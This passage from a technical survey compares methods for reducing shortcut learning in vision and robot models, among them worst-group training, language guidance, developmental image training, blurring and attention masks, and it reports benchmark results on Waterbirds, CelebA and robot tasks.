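The method requires a group label for every training image, but the labels can be imperfect. In one test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%. But lipstick is a close substitute for gender, so someone had to know roughly what the cue was.

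Researchers can also combine the worst-group objective with self-supervised training. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) first trains a representation to ignore backgrounds, then trains a classifier with that objective. It weights all groups equally at the start of the second stage, because the objective is sensitive to noisy examples from small groups.

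### Adding information from language

In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of using a frozen language model to discourage shortcuts without identifying them. Explicit guidance adds a loss that makes the similarities between images match the similarities between descriptions of their classes. Implicit guidance passes the image representation through a frozen block of the language model before classification.

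They tested both on CIFAR-10 with a different tint for each class, on CelebA with training faces that were mostly blonde women and non-blonde men, and on Waterbirds. These are the accuracies on the tinted test and on the groups that contradict the training correlation:

| Test images | No guidance | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinted CIFAR-10 | 16.5% | 18.2% | 18.5% |
| CelebA, blonde men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
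| CelebA, non-blonde women | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Waterbirds, landbirds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

The guided networks improved substantially on CelebA but still misclassified about four in five waterbirds on land. The baselines are much weaker than in the earlier studies, so the scores are not directly comparable with those for last-layer retraining.

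The form of the explicit loss suggests why it helps so little on Waterbirds. Every image of a class has the same description, so the target similarity is 1 for any two images of the same class and one fixed value for any two images of different classes. If 95% of backgrounds match the bird, a network that sorts images only by background will produce the target similarity for about 90% of pairs. The descriptions contain information about how the classes relate, but not about which part of the picture to use.

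### Changing the images

Standard augmentations don't reliably remove a shortcut. *Corner Cases* (2025) compared a ResNet-50 trained without augmentations to one trained with a combination of several strong augmentations. The augmentations raised accuracy on three of four groups of test images but lowered it on the fourth, for objects of every size. A self-supervised masked autoencoder showed a similar pattern across the groups.

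Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, changed the training images more systematically. Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their vision sharpens over years. The researchers altered the images in the same order, using measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. In one version, each pass through the data corresponded to two months of life. All the test images were sharp.

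A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. A mild version of the developmental training raised the shape bias to 0.70 and the accuracy to 65.03%. A stronger version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the strongest reached 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old child.

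Contrast mattered most. In a separate comparison, shape bias was 0.85 with the full treatment, 0.73 with contrast alone, and 0.41 with sharpness alone. Order also mattered, since networks given the same alterations in random order chose the outline less often. The stronger version increased shape bias in eight other architectures, including transformers. Lu and colleagues report the same pattern for self-supervised networks trained with SimCLR and BYOL on three image collections.

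If one change to the images moves both kinds of network in the same direction, that is moderate evidence that the images are a shared cause of their behaviour. It is not stronger because weakening fine detail would push almost any learner towards outlines, whatever first made it rely on texture. The treatment also partly changes the training procedure, since the order of the images matters. A stronger test would train each kind of network on ordinary images and on developmental images, then compare shape bias and compute error consistency for every pair of networks. If the images are the main cause, networks trained on the same images with different objectives should agree more than networks trained on different images with the same objective.

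Blurring can also help without any retraining. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images for a large CLIP network, its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37. This halved the gap between the network's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again gave 0.35. Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had used as a classifier, also shrinks its inputs to that size. Its earlier record of 0.31 may therefore be due more to resizing than to learning to generate images.

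The CLIP network did not change, so it could already use coarse structure when fine detail didn't interfere. Error consistency may have risen partly because blur brought the network's accuracy closer to people's.

### Directing attention to the object

Another approach is to remove the background or discourage a network from using it. Rammohan and colleagues cropped each image around the regions that received the most attention from a small DINOv2, then gave the crops to the largest DINOv2. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.8% to 95.3% without group labels. But on Animals, worst-class accuracy fell from 75.9% to 70.8%, perhaps because the crops left out useful parts of the animals.

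Their study also found that a small self-supervised DINO directed 68.9% of its attention to the box around the bird in Waterbirds images, while a supervised transformer with the same architecture and training photographs located objects poorly. But attention to the bird doesn't guarantee that a classifier will rely on it. The small DINOv2 also attended mostly to the birds, and its ordinary probe still had a worst-group accuracy of only 72.7%.

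In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used masks to guide a robot model's attention. A small network produces a mask that marks the robot and the objects that matter for an instruction. During fine-tuning, an extra loss penalises the difference between this mask and the model's attention. The mask doesn't remove the background, and the robot no longer needs the mask after training.

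The researchers tested the robots in simulation with three to five unrelated objects placed at random on the table. These are the success rates for π0.5:

| Task | Familiar scene, ordinary | Familiar scene, masks | Added objects, ordinary | Added objects, masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 94% | 96% | 61% | 88% |
| Coffee | 90% | 92% | 58% | 85% |
| Threading | 82% | 88% | 46% | 77% |
| Square | 86% | 93% | 49% | 73% |

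Three other models also improved on these tasks. The masks can't remove a cue on the relevant object, such as the cup's colour in Gerigk and colleagues' experiment, because they direct the model's attention to the cup.

### The knowledge each repair needs

The repairs differ most in what their designers have to know beforehand:

| Repair | Knowledge required | Main cost | Test on cues not specified in advance |
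|---|---|---|---|
| New last layer | the cue, labelled in a small balanced set | 0.7 to 4.9 points of average accuracy | new contexts, with mixed results |
| Worst-group training | the cue, labelled in every training example | 1.4 to 3.5 points of average accuracy | only a close substitute for the cue |
| Language guidance | descriptions of the classes | up to 2.9 points on ordinary images for the implicit form, none for the explicit form | three cues, with many errors remaining |
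| Developmental images | no particular cue | from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 4.3 or more | shapes hidden in scenes, with clear gains |
| Blurring test images | no particular cue | loss of fine detail | none beyond the benchmark used to choose the blur |
| Cropping by attention | that the foreground object is what matters | a second network, and lower accuracy on some tests | new contexts, without improvement |
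| Masks for robots | which objects matter | annotated video frames | random added objects, with large gains |

Lu and colleagues chose the strength of developmental training partly by shape bias, so the hidden-shapes test is a useful separate check. Each picture in the test shows a scene whose objects together form a larger shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named that shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and the ResNet-50 given the strongest developmental training named it in 36.2%.

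A method that needs no group labels for training may still need them to choose its settings. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all methods in this field use group-labelled data this way. Labelling also gets harder with more suspected cues, because each added cue with two values doubles the number of groups. Sagawa and colleagues' test with five attributes and two hair colours had 64 groups, and ten attributes would give 2,048. Even a large dataset may then have no examples in some groups, and the groups don't cover cues that nobody has thought of.
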